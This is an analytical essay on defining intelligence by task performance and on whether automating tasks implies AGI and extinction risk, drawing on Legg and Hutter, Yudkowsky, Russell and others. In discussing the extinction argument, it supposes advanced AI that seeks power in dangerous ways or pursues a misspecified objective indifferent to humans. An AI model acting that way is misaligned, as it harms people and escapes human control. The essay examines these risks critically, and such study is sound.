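# Defining intelligence as the capacity to solve intellectual tasks in pursuit of goals, and what this implies about automating it

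## The definition and the argument built on it

Many writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) define intelligence as the capacity to solve intellectual tasks in pursuit of goals. This "task definition" has several rival wordings, all of which judge a person or a machine by results. Many people who argue that AI could cause human extinction start from it. They add the "mechanistic claim" that intelligence results from ordinary physical processes that a machine could also carry out, and conclude that automating the tasks means automating intelligence.

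### What the words mean

A capacity is something a system could do given the chance, even if it isn't doing it now. A sleeping chess player still has the capacity to play chess. One success is weak evidence of a capacity because it may be luck. A thief who guesses a four-digit PIN on the first try had one chance in 10,000 and will probably fail with the next card. *Defining Intelligence*, a paper that proposes a shared vocabulary for psychologists and computer scientists, emphasizes "maximal capacity for completing novel goals successfully". "Maximal" refers to the best a system can do rather than what it usually does, and "novel" excludes goals it has already rehearsed. The task definition doesn't mention novelty, so a system might satisfy its literal wording by looking up stored answers.

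An intellectual task is one whose difficulty lies in working out what to do, not in strength or dexterity. Getting a piano up a staircase is difficult in both ways, because the movers have to lift it and also work out whether it will clear the turn on the landing. Work at a computer is almost purely intellectual, since the only physical part is typing and clicking, which is why it is often the benchmark in these arguments.

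A goal is the outcome that decides whether an attempt succeeded. For someone planning a train journey, it might be to arrive by nine o'clock for under £40. The goal need not be the system's own. An accountant who files a client's tax return is pursuing the client's goal, but the work takes just as much intelligence. The blog essay *AI doom* requires agency as well as problem-solving, arguing that people solve problems for their own purposes, whereas a calculator or a chatbot does nothing until a human gives it a task. Under the task definition, a system that waits for instructions can still be intelligent.

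### What the definition leaves out

This definition does not require consciousness, so a system that solves intellectual tasks counts as intelligent whether or not it feels anything. Nor does it require good motives or wisdom, in the sense of judging which goals are worth having. A fraudster who empties bank accounts and evades the police is highly intelligent by this definition. Knowledge helps someone who has the capacity to solve tasks, but it is not enough by itself. A student who can recite a medical textbook but cannot work out what is wrong with a patient has plenty of knowledge and little of that capacity.

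A textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, defends this narrow definition on practical grounds. If a system can plan, manipulate or deceive, the danger exists whether the ability came from "real understanding" or from sophisticated pattern matching, so the useful questions are what the system can do, how well, and over what range of tasks. That seems right, but the task definition doesn't include malice or desire, so anyone who starts from it needs a separate premise to claim that a machine will *want* to do something to people.

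Some writers doubt that the argument needs a careful definition at all. In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that someone caught in a forest fire burns whether or not they understand the chemistry. Machines that covered the Earth in their own infrastructure, they argue, would be just as deadly without an agreed definition of intelligence. The comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks a vague definition makes people safe, but it is less useful for predicting whether such machines will exist. The argument from automated tasks is a forecast, and it rests partly on the definition.

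### Three systems to test it on

Three systems of very different reach are useful for checking the definition and each later step of the argument.

- A **pocket calculator**, such as the old Casio in *AI doom*, does arithmetic faster and more reliably than any person and does nothing else.
- **Stockfish** is a chess program that no human can beat, though, as the magazine Maize points out, it works in one narrow domain and its goal comes from someone else.
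- A **language-model agent of 2026** is a program built around a large language model (an AI system that learns from enormous amounts of text to produce more of it), with tools that let it read files, search the web, write and run code, and carry on through many steps towards a goal that a user sets.

The calculator and Stockfish are narrow AI in the loose sense that each does one kind of thing. **Artificial general intelligence (AGI)**, by contrast, is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Authors differ on how many tasks the AI must handle and how well it must do them. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) requires it to handle any cognitive task that a human can accomplish. OpenAI's definition, quoted by CeSIA, requires systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", which leaves out much of what people do with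 their minds. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* sorts the uses of the term into grades. A weak AGI performs at about the level of an average person. A full AGI performs roughly all human intellectual tasks at expert level or better, works on its own, and learns efficiently.

Because these thresholds are so far apart, people can agree about what a system does and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a *Nature* commentary that AGI has arrived by reasonable standards, according to *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. *Keep the Future Human* lists no current example of its full grade.

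**Superintelligence** is AI that far exceeds the best humans across nearly all intellectual tasks. The breadth matters because, as AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon* points out, a basic calculator would qualify if the word meant only "better than humans". **Automating a task** means having a machine achieve the task's result without a person doing the thinking. Payroll software automates the calculation of wages, even though it works nothing like a bookkeeper's mind.

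### The Compendium

The main example of the argument is *The Compendium*, an online document about extinction risk for readers with no background in AI. Connor Leahy, then head of the AI company Conjecture, published it in 2024 with his co-authors Gabriel Alfour, Chris Scammell, Andrea Miotti and Adam Shimi.

In their summary, the authors concede that humanity has no formal theory of intelligence, so people have to go by what they can observe, which is that AI is rapidly passing human benchmarks. Each time a machine takes over another human task, the gap between artificial and human intelligence narrows. Once AI can do every task that a person can do on a computer, it "will functionally be AGI". The word "functionally" limits the claim to what the system does, whatever its inner nature. Such a system could also do AI research, and the authors expect that it would then quickly become superintelligent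 and later far more powerful still. They compare the result to the extinctions that humans have caused among other species, mostly without malice. They think humanity could go extinct in the same way, because it would be powerless to control systems that reshape the world without caring what happens to people.

Some people who don't want AI development to stop also use a computer-work benchmark. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, describes a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and has every interface available to a human working virtually, including a mouse, a keyboard and internet access. His bar for quality is much higher than The Compendium's, but the range of tasks is about the same.

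Leahy explained the reasoning in a November 2024 podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI*, using the example of running a company. That job consists of smaller tasks, such as talking to people, working out what they are thinking, reasoning about products and the economy, making decisions, and writing. ChatGPT could already do many but not all of these at the time, and Leahy expected the rest to follow as systems gained longer memories and greater coherence. In Leahy's view, a machine that does these tasks needs no additional "magic algorithm" to be truly intelligent.

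The interviewer suggested agency as a possible missing ingredient. Leahy replied that the word refers to nothing real unless someone ties it to a specific property of an algorithm. The interviewer offered the ability to achieve a goal over a longer time, and Leahy agreed that AI was getting better at that. Leahy generally restates whatever machines are said to lack as something measurable, then observes that AI is improving on that measure. This usefully turns a vague complaint into a test, but it also makes the argument nearly impossible to refute. If critics name something that can't be restated this way, Leahy can dismiss it as unscientific, so no reply could show that the list of tasks left something out.

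Leahy said that a real science of intelligence, which does not yet exist, would produce statements such as "to drive a car, a system must be at least this intelligent". The nearest thing Leahy could point to is a result about sorting. A list of 1,000 items can stand in 1,000! different orders (1,000 × 999 × 998 × ... × 1). Each comparison of two items can at best halve the number of orders still possible, so any method that sorts by comparing pairs needs, in the worst case, at least log₂(1,000!) comparisons, or about 8,530. No one can do a calculation like that for driving, let alone for running a company. Developers do have "scaling laws", which Leahy compared to the patterns Victorian naturalists noticed in the sizes of beetles. These formulas predict how a model's error falls as developers add data and computing power, but not which abilities will come with the lower error.

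Because nobody has a theory of intelligence, critics have no basis for insisting that machines lack "real" intelligence, but nobody can calculate how hard the remaining tasks are either. Leahy's answer was that on an exponential curve the second half takes no longer than the last doubling. Something that took a century to reach 3 units, and now doubles every two years, reaches 96 after ten more years and passes 100 soon afterwards. This arithmetic doesn't show that the share of tasks AI can do follows such a curve, and Leahy granted that some tasks are harder than others and will take longer.

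Talking about a narrowing "gap" also assumes that machines and people can be ordered along a single line. The philosophy paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* notes that predictions of exponential growth in intelligence depend on such an ordering, because without one there is no single quantity to grow. Stockfish is hard to place on any such line because it is better than every human at chess but worse than a small child at almost everything else.

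### The argument in five steps

With these pieces in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Intelligence is the capacity to solve intellectual tasks in pursuit of goals.
2. This capacity results from ordinary physical processes that a machine could also carry out.
3. So automating intellectual tasks automates intelligence.
4. AI research consists of intellectual tasks.
5. So AI can improve AI past the human level, with a risk of human extinction.

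The summary of The Compendium doesn't give a one-line definition of intelligence like the one in step 1, but its way of measuring the gap makes sense only under a similar definition. Steps 3 to 5 follow the summary closely. The idea in step 5 that machines could design better machines goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965.

An argument like this can fail because a premise is false or because the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true, so a valid argument can still have a false conclusion if one of its premises is false. For example, someone could argue that anything that beats humans at a mental task is superintelligent, that a calculator beats humans at arithmetic, and that a calculator is therefore superintelligent. This argument is valid, but its first premise is false. An argument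 can also have true premises and be invalid. Every chess grandmaster can solve chess problems, and so can Stockfish, but it doesn't follow that Stockfish is a grandmaster, which is a title for people.

The five-step argument is not strictly valid. The gap in its first half is at step 3. Suppose an office has 200 kinds of task and its owners automate all of them. The definition is about capacity, and the machines may have no capacity for task 201, which nobody has seen before. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, on Yudkowsky and Soares's website, raises the possibility that current AI systems lack some important component of general intelligence and, on tasks that yield to practice, make up for it with massive amounts of practice and memorisation. It leaves open whether they do. To close the gap, the argument needs a further premise, that a system which can do enough known tasks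 can also do unfamiliar ones.

Step 5 needs two additions. It needs the claim that AI research by machines would continue past the human level instead of stalling near it, and it needs an account of what a superhuman system would do, because great ability alone does not make a system dangerous. Leahy and colleagues' account is that the system would be indifferent. A reader commenting on the summary of Leahy and colleagues objected that a small man can control a giant machine so long as it has a cockpit, and that nothing shows a powerful AI must lack one. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a philosophers' survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, treats the danger as a problem in its own right, the Problem of Power-Seeking. Under certain assumptions, advanced AI systems are likely to seek power in dangerous ways in pursuit of their goals. Neither the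 task definition nor the mechanistic claim includes those assumptions.

With the missing premises added, the conclusion follows, and the remaining dispute is over whether the premises are true. A long argument is easy to overrate because each step can seem safe on its own. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of each of five premises, assuming the earlier ones hold, should be only about 59 per cent sure of all five (0.9⁵). The conclusion could be more probable than that, because AI could also become dangerous in a way that doesn't depend on all five premises.

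## Choosing the wording of the definition

The argument's first premise is a definition of intelligence, which writers on AI risk word in at least six ways. The wordings sound similar but lead to different verdicts on some cases, such as a bored child or someone who has just become rich. Anyone judging the argument therefore has to choose one wording and use it throughout.

### The wordings in use

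The best-known wording comes from a survey, *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), which gathered 71 informal definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Many of them differed only in phrasing. Three features recurred. Intelligence belongs to an agent (in this literature, anything that perceives and acts) interacting with an environment, it involves success at some goal, and it depends on coping with different goals and environments. Legg and Hutter combined these features by defining intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and they also gave the definition a mathematical form. It doesn't mention learning or understanding because both help an agent succeed, so Legg and Hutter took them to be implicit.

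Eliezer Yudkowsky described intelligence in 2008 as "efficient cross-domain optimization", where optimization means pushing events towards outcomes that the agent prefers. Luke Muehlhauser explained the phrase for newcomers in *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"* (2011), a chapter of the online book *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning (working out how to achieve a goal). The computer scientist Stuart Russell writes in *If We Succeed* (2022) that a machine is intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve its objectives.

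Richard Ngo, a former DeepMind engineer, came closest to the task definition in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), which defines intelligence as the ability to do well on a broad range of cognitive tasks. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares divide the work of intelligence into "prediction" and "steering".

### Results or inner workings

All six wordings define intelligence by what a system does. Any process that reliably produced good plans would meet Bostrom's definition, even though it sounds like a list of mental activities. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares compare intelligence to an engine. A rocket engine, an electric motor and the muscles of a hamster in a wheel have almost nothing in common inside, but all turn some other form of energy into motion. Similarly, the stock market predicts share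 prices far better than any individual, though it works nothing like a single brain.

Judging intelligence by results lets us compare systems that don't resemble people. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, complained that the dictionary and psychological definitions in Legg's collection were "mere black boxes containing human parts". If we define intelligence as the ability to understand and reason, someone who wants to build an intelligent machine still has to find out what understanding and reasoning are.

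The AI pioneer John McCarthy opened a 1983 note, also called *Defining Intelligence*, by remarking that defining intelligence is "not very fruitful" for AI. He thought researchers had to identify a collection of mechanisms underlying intelligence and analyse them separately, such as searching through a tree of possible moves, matching patterns, learning from experience and drawing logical inferences. The programs of the time had only a few of these mechanisms, and McCarthy was sure that others had yet to be discovered.

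McCarthy then tried to describe intelligence anyway, writing that an intelligent entity is good at understanding its situation and good at deciding what to do, assuming it has goals. He added that successful action may demonstrate this understanding but isn't the same as it. By 2004 he had shortened the description to "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", which Legg and Hutter include in their collection.

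If McCarthy was right about the mechanisms, a machine with only a few of them could do well on many tasks but fail on those that require a missing one. Suppose two students each solve all 200 practice problems, one by working them out and the other by memorising the answers. On 50 new problems, the first student solves 45 and the second solves 3, which reveals a difference in how they work that the practice scores did not show.

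Ngo came to a similar view in a forum discussion of the report in June 2021. Ngo wrote that a behavioural definition had been a good start when people were more reluctant to talk about AGI, but that a definition in terms of processes such as planning and abstraction would now be more useful. For an argument about extinction, defining intelligence by results still seems better, for the practical reason that CeSIA gives. However, a machine's inner workings are evidence about how it will handle tasks that nobody has tried on it yet.

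### Solving tasks or achieving goals

The same discussion began when a reader called Linch objected that Ngo had credited Legg with a definition about doing well on cognitive tasks, whereas Legg had written about achieving goals. Linch gave the example of a child who, without any particular interest, does Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which one picks the piece that completes a pattern.

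Suppose the child solves 50 of the 60 puzzles, but attempted them only because a teacher put the booklet on the desk. The score shows strong performance on cognitive tasks, but it is weak evidence of an ability to achieve goals, because solving the puzzles was never one of the child's goals. If the child wanted to be outside by noon, they may even have failed to achieve their goal. Linch thought that people usually mean performance on cognitive tasks when they talk about human intelligence, and the ability to achieve goals when they talk about machine intelligence. At least one psychologist in Legg and Hutter's collection, Cyril Burt, tried to rule out the effects of a child's "zeal, interest, industry".

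Ngo replied that the two wordings are closer than they look. In Legg and Hutter's technical version, the environment includes a reward, so the goal comes with the environment and each environment amounts to a task. The word "goal" therefore means the same as it does in the task definition. The agent's body is also part of the environment, so physical strength doesn't make an agent more intelligent. Ngo had added the word "cognitive" to make that clear.

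Linch also worried that if intelligence is whatever helps an agent achieve its goals, then being more intelligent can never, by definition, be a disadvantage overall. Yet a negotiator who is plainly not very clever may win trust that a cleverer rival doesn't get. Whether being cleverer helps an agent achieve its goals is an empirical question, which shouldn't be settled by definition. The task wording leaves it open, since the negotiator can solve fewer problems and still close more deals. This seems a good reason to prefer that wording.

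A definition that required the goals to be the system's own, as *AI doom* does, would leave out the machines that worry Russell most. In what he calls the standard model of AI, people define the objectives and the machine pursues them. He thinks a machine that is highly competent at pursuing a badly specified objective is enough for a catastrophe.

The goals don't have to be sensible. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pain except when it falls on a Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a pinprick on a Wednesday. Parfit calls this irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but he prefers the word "intelligence" to "rationality" because such a man could still plan brilliantly.

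### Prediction and steering

Yudkowsky and Soares's division shows where goals enter. People can judge a prediction by checking it against what happens, and they otherwise need only a fair way to score uncertain predictions.

Suppose a forecaster correctly thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of a blue sky and a 20 per cent chance of a grey one. An obvious scheme, paying her in proportion to the probability she gave to whatever happened, would reward her for exaggerating. If she reports her real opinion, she earns 0.8 on blue days and 0.2 on grey ones, for an average of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.64, which leaves out the grey days.) If she claims to be certain of blue, she earns 1 on blue days and nothing on grey ones, for an average of 0.80.

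We can fix this by scoring her by the logarithm of the probability instead. If she reports a probability *q* of blue, her average score is 0.8 ln *q* + 0.2 ln(1 − *q*). The slope of this curve is 0.8/*q* − 0.2/(1 − *q*), which is zero only at *q* = 0.8, so her average score is highest when she reports what she believes. Logarithmic scores are negative, and scores closer to zero are better.

| Reported chance of blue | Average under proportional reward | Average under logarithmic score |
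|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.62 | −0.526 |
| 80% | 0.68 | −0.500 |
| 90% | 0.74 | −0.545 |
| 99% | 0.79 | −0.929 |
| 100% | 0.80 | minus infinity |

Other scoring rules also reward honesty, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that only the logarithm gives the same total score whether the forecaster answers one big question or several small ones. Suppose she gives 80 per cent to a blue sky and, independently, 50 per cent to dry ground, and both happen. Her scores are −0.223 and −0.693, which add up to −0.916. If she had answered a single question about both, she would have given 40 per cent to "blue and dry", and the logarithm of 0.4 is also −0.916. AI developers use this kind of score to train models to predict.

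Steering has no such rule, because nobody can judge it without knowing the destination. Yudkowsky and Soares call the destination a free parameter, a setting that skill alone doesn't determine. If Alice hates pineapple pizza and Bob likes it, ending up with one is a failure for Alice and a success for Bob. Two excellent forecasters with the same information will tend to agree because they are predicting the same reality, but two excellent generals may be trying to destroy each other. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that more training will tend to correct an AI's predictions but won't automatically correct its aims, a point closely related to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis.

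Scoring predictions is less objective than this suggests, because somebody has to choose the questions. Suppose forecaster A averages −0.3 on the weather and −0.9 on elections, while forecaster B averages −0.6 and −0.5. On a test with nine weather questions for every election question, A wins by −0.36 to −0.59. With the proportions reversed, B wins by −0.51 to −0.84. Prediction is also hard to separate cleanly from steering in practice. Yudkowsky and Soares say that predicting the physical world well can involve designing experiments and changing course when they go wrong, which is steering.

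### Success alone or success per resource

Muehlhauser imagines that Bill Gates gives someone ten billion dollars. That person can now achieve many more goals in many more environments, so by a literal reading of Legg and Hutter's definition they have become more intelligent, but hardly anyone would agree. Muehlhauser's solution, which follows Yudkowsky, is to divide the agent's "optimization power" by the resources it used.

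Yudkowsky explained the first of these quantities, optimization power, in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It depends on the share of all possible outcomes that are at least as good, by the agent's own preferences, as the one it achieved. Each halving of that share adds one bit. If only one of 32 legal moves in a chess position wins, finding it takes 5 bits, because 32 is 2⁵. If four moves win, finding one takes 3 bits.

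This measures how rare a success is, rather than how hard it is to achieve. A commenter called Toby gave Yudkowsky the example of two jobs that each produce a string of ten million ones and zeros. In the first, all the digits must be the same. Only two strings qualify, so the job scores 9,999,999 bits, although a beginner could program it in a minute. In the second, the string must play as a pleasant song. Far more strings qualify, so the job scores fewer bits, but it is much harder. Yudkowsky answered that the first job looks easy only because a person sees the short program at once. It would be harder than the second for someone who tried strings at random and learned only whether each one passed. That is true, but most people who ask how intelligent a system is want to know about the difficulty that remains after the obvious shortcuts.

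The division also has problems, and Yudkowsky conceded that it was "handwaving". One mind might achieve 40 bits with a trillion calculations and another 80 bits with two trillion. Their ratios are equal, but the second mind has hit a target about a trillion (2⁴⁰) times smaller. Yudkowsky thought the second was probably better designed. The ratio can also fall as a system becomes more capable. If tripling the first mind's computing power takes it to 80 bits, its ratio drops from 40 bits per trillion calculations to about 27.

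A definition that ignored resources altogether would also be strange. Natural selection produced eyes and wings, but it took billions of years, and Yudkowsky didn't want a definition that made it look as intelligent as human engineers. A simpler solution is to compare systems that have equal resources. In a talk on Edge, also titled *Defining Intelligence*, Russell describes looking for the best possible program for a particular machine in a particular environment, given that the machine can do only so much computing before the world changes. For people, this means comparing those who have the same amount of money in the bank. This method ranks systems but doesn't measure how far apart they are.

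For the extinction argument, total ability matters more than efficiency. A machine that could outwit a government would be no less dangerous if it needed its own power station, though its running costs would affect how soon anyone built it and how many copies they could run. The task definition suits this argument because it doesn't mention resources, as long as nobody mistakes a system's money or equipment for its intelligence.

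### One domain or many

Russell's wording doesn't mention range. He counts a thermostat as an agent, and one that keeps a room at 20 degrees achieves its objective almost perfectly, so under his wording alone it would be hard to deny that the thermostat is highly intelligent. Legg and Hutter's "wide range of environments", Yudkowsky's "cross-domain" and Ngo's "broad range" all exclude the thermostat.

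Muehlhauser argues for including breadth in the definition because it explains how humans gained power over other species. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can do the other's job, while a person can watch both and build a dam with a honeycomb structure. In 2011 the quiz program Watson could beat people at *Jeopardy!*, but it could not have found its own electricity if told to. If Muehlhauser is right, a forecast about machines taking that power from humans should use a definition that includes breadth.

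Definitions that refer to a "wide" or "broad" range of tasks are vague, because neither word has an agreed threshold. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), Ngo acknowledged that defining AGI as AI that performs comparably to humans on a wide range of tasks is not very precise, because people don't understand what general intelligence is. Breadth also brings back the difficulty of ranking machines and people on a single scale. Russell concludes from this difficulty that there will be no single moment at which AI "exceeds human intelligence".

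The wording of the definition affects which of the three test systems count as intelligent. If efficiency in one domain were enough, the pocket calculator would count as highly intelligent, because it does sums almost without error on a tiny battery. So would Stockfish, which plays chess better than any person. Every wording that requires breadth excludes both. The language-model agent gets its goals from a user, which disqualifies it only if the definition requires self-chosen goals. It works in enough domains to pass a loose test of breadth easily, but whether it passes a strict one depends on the tasks in the test.

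### What a chosen definition can prove

A critic could accept all this and still object that a definition proves nothing about the world, just as calling whales fish doesn't give them gills. In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, the software engineer Keith Adams (2026) argues that fears of an AI catastrophe rest on intuitions about a word with no technical meaning. Adams would rather rely on computational complexity, the branch of mathematics that studies how much work any computer must do to solve a problem.

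Muehlhauser responds by no longer using the word, as in the party game Taboo, where players have to describe "baseball" without saying "bat" or "pitch". Two people who argue about whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody is there may agree on every fact. One uses "sound" to mean vibrations in the air and the other uses it to mean an experience in someone's head, so the argument ends once they each say what they mean.

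The five-step argument can also be restated without the word "intelligence". Step 1 then disappears, and step 3 shrinks to the claim that machines which can solve intellectual tasks can solve intellectual tasks. The factual claim that machines can come to do these tasks remains, along with the premises that steps 3 and 5 were missing. Adams is right that the word can't support any of these claims, but the argument doesn't need it to. A critic who wants to defeat the argument has to dispute one of the claims themselves.

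Some definitions are still better than others. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, judges them by four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: similarity to the ordinary meaning, exactness, fruitfulness for science, and simplicity. When zoologists stopped counting whales as fish, they gave up some similarity for a more useful concept. Defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres would be exact and simple, but unrelated to what people mean by the word. By these criteria, dividing by resources gains similarity, because it deals with the ten billion dollars, but loses exactness. The task definition is simple and useful for forecasting but inexact, because it doesn't specify which tasks count. *What is Intelligence?* (2013), from MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, similarly defends a working definition as imprecise but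 useful.

One limit of Muehlhauser's method is that people forget the substitution. Someone who has shown that machines will be intelligent in the sense of solving tasks may then assume that they will be wise or understanding, as the everyday word suggests. Experts can also shift between meanings. The forum essay *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* accuses Bostrom of using three different conceptions of intelligence in *Superintelligence*: the ability to perform most human cognitive tasks, a quantity on a single scale, and skill at means-ends reasoning. A system can fit one conception without fitting the others. Stockfish, for example, is superb at means-ends reasoning within chess but can't perform most human cognitive tasks.

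Russell and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell ran into this problem in a 2021 episode of the podcast *The Munk Debates* about whether the quest for "true AI" is a great existential risk. According to a summary by the Computing Community Consortium, Russell compared an AI with a fixed objective to King Midas, whose wish turned his food and family to gold. According to a forum post titled *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, Mitchell replied that a machine that used up all the energy in the universe on some simple task would lack common sense, so calling it superhumanly intelligent would be a mistake. The post concludes that the two did not really disagree about the dangers of powerful machines. Russell was using "intelligent" to mean able to influence the future flexibly, while Mitchell meant something closer to friendly or helpful.

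In *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, Mitchell (2019) argued that general intelligence can't exist without common sense, values and social judgment, and that these would temper a machine's pursuit of its objectives. Stated without the word "intelligence", the claim is that no machine could be highly competent across many domains and also lack those restraints. Russell thinks such a machine is possible, so they disagree about a fact and not only about the word. Mitchell admitted having no proof. Con artists are some evidence against the claim, since they often understand exactly what their victims want and use that knowledge to rob them.

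## Choosing the tasks and turning the definition into a measure

A "capacity to solve intellectual tasks" can't be measured until somebody lists the tasks and decides how much each one counts. In the example of the two forecasters, changing the mix of weather and election questions changed which of them did better. The Compendium's benchmark, everything a person can do on a computer, gives a rough list of tasks but no weights, so "the gap is narrowing" could mean many different things.

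### A formula that covers every task

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to avoid favouring any particular tasks. They turned their definition, about achieving goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula that covers every task a computer could set:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum (Σ) runs over all the environments in a set called E. The symbols mean the following.

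- **π** is the agent. It can be anything that takes in the history so far and picks the next action, including a person pressing buttons.
- **μ** is an environment, which responds to each action with something to observe and a reward. The reward defines the goal.
- **E** contains every environment that a computer program can describe, provided its total reward never exceeds 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
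- **K(μ)** is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. The program runs on a "reference machine", a computer that somebody has to choose beforehand.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the environment's weight. A 1-bit environment has a weight of 1/2, a 2-bit one 1/4 and a 10-bit one 1/1,024.
- **Υ** (upsilon) is the agent's final score.

In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, somebody tosses two coins and the player wins a prize for guessing the number of heads. If we scale the prizes so that they add up to at most 1, a player who always guesses one head expects to win 0.5, while one who guesses at random expects about 0.33. The formula multiplies the player's expected winnings by the game's weight and adds the results from every other environment.

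Simple environments weigh more partly because there are infinitely many environments, so equal weights would add up to infinity. The other reason is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 will probably expect 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits those four numbers equally well, but it gives 58 next. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that favours agents who make the simple guess, and halving the weight for each extra bit achieves this on average.

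A simple environment can be hard, while an enormously complicated one would be easy if it gave the full reward whatever the agent did, since the agent could succeed by doing nothing.

The weights give specialized systems low scores. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could only play chess, which is just one environment and has a fairly long description. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learning program that keeps a table of how well actions have worked and usually repeats the best one.

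These weights are also tiny for most of the work people do. If the shortest description of a job took 1,000 bits, its weight would be about 10⁻³⁰¹. Nearly all of an agent's score would come from environments far simpler than running a company or doing research. Legg and Hutter wondered whether people would score especially high compared with some learning algorithms, since so much of the brain is specialised for human senses. Because people may not stand out on this measure, it is a strange basis for predicting whether machines could take control from them.

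The formula also depends on how early rewards are weighed against later ones. One agent might quickly find a way to earn 0.9 in every round. Another might explore for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 in each, and then earn 1.0 in every later round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter considered setting a rate at which later rewards lose value, but any rate would be arbitrary. They capped the total reward instead, so that each environment determines how much its early and late rewards are worth.

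Nobody can compute the score exactly, because that requires knowing the length of the shortest program for each environment. Writing a 50-bit program for an environment shows that the shortest one is at most 50 bits long, but doesn't rule out a shorter one. Running all the shorter programs can't settle the question in general, because some programs never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify them.

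Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a practical test. If mathematicians had defined a random sequence as one that passes a certain list of tests, somebody could construct a sequence with a regular pattern that passed them all. They argue that it is better to define the ideal and look for good approximations to it. For intelligence, they suggest testing agents in randomly generated environments.

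### How the weights can decide the winner

Choosing a reference machine reintroduces a choice of tasks, because an environment's weight depends on the length of its description on that machine. An environment may have a short description on one machine and a longer one on another, just as a square root takes one keystroke on a calculator with a square-root key and dozens on a calculator without one.

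In a toy case with three environments, a specialist scores 1 in the first and 0 in the other two, while a generalist scores 0.6 in all three. The table shows their totals on two reference machines.

| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Lengths of the three descriptions | 1, 2 and 3 bits | 1, 3 and 4 bits |
| Weights | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 0.5, 0.125, 0.0625 |
| Specialist's total | 0.5 | 0.5 |
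| Generalist's total | 0.6 × 0.875 = 0.525 | 0.6 × 0.6875 = 0.4125 |

The generalist scores higher on machine A and the specialist on machine B, although neither agent has changed. Switching machines can lengthen a description by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that lets the new machine simulate the old one. Here two descriptions grow by only one bit, which is enough to reverse the ranking. Legg and Hutter list objectivity among the measure's virtues, but acknowledge that changing the reference machine can reverse the ranking of agents.

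Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that a suitable reference machine can make almost any policy (a complete rule for choosing actions) look close to the best or the worst possible. Their method relies on an environment that rewards an agent for following a script and permanently stops the rewards the first time the agent departs from it.

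For instance, the script might be "always press the left button". We can design a machine that describes this environment in 1 bit and needs 10 more bits than an ordinary machine to describe every other environment. The weights on an ordinary machine add up to at most 1, so all the other environments together now weigh at most 1/1,024. An agent that mindlessly presses left scores at least 0.5, while an agent that tries the right button first, as a curious learner might, scores less than 0.001. A machine built around the opposite script would reverse the result. Even AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine, can score near the bottom on another.

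Defenders can reply that nobody would choose such a machine. Legg and Hutter proposed allowing only simple reference machines, and expected that switching between those would make little difference to highly capable agents. But they admitted that no one had found an elegant way to identify the simplest machine.

Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. An agent that scored 0.7 in all three toy environments would beat the generalist on any machine. However, Leike and Hutter proved that no agent can beat another in this way across all computable environments, because for every policy there is some environment where any departure from it lowers the score. Such comparisons are therefore possible only on a limited list of tasks, which somebody has to choose.

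I think the formula still works as a theoretical definition, but it can't provide an impartial ranking, because whoever decides which reference machines are natural is also indirectly deciding which tasks matter.

### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019), then an engineer at Google, proposed measuring how a system gets its skills. He argued that skill at a fixed task reveals little about a machine's intelligence, because developers can produce that skill by supplying unlimited training examples or writing their own knowledge of the task into the program. A person who plays chess well had to learn it, so they must be good at learning and could probably have learned many other things, whereas a chess program's skill may show only that its programmers were good at learning.

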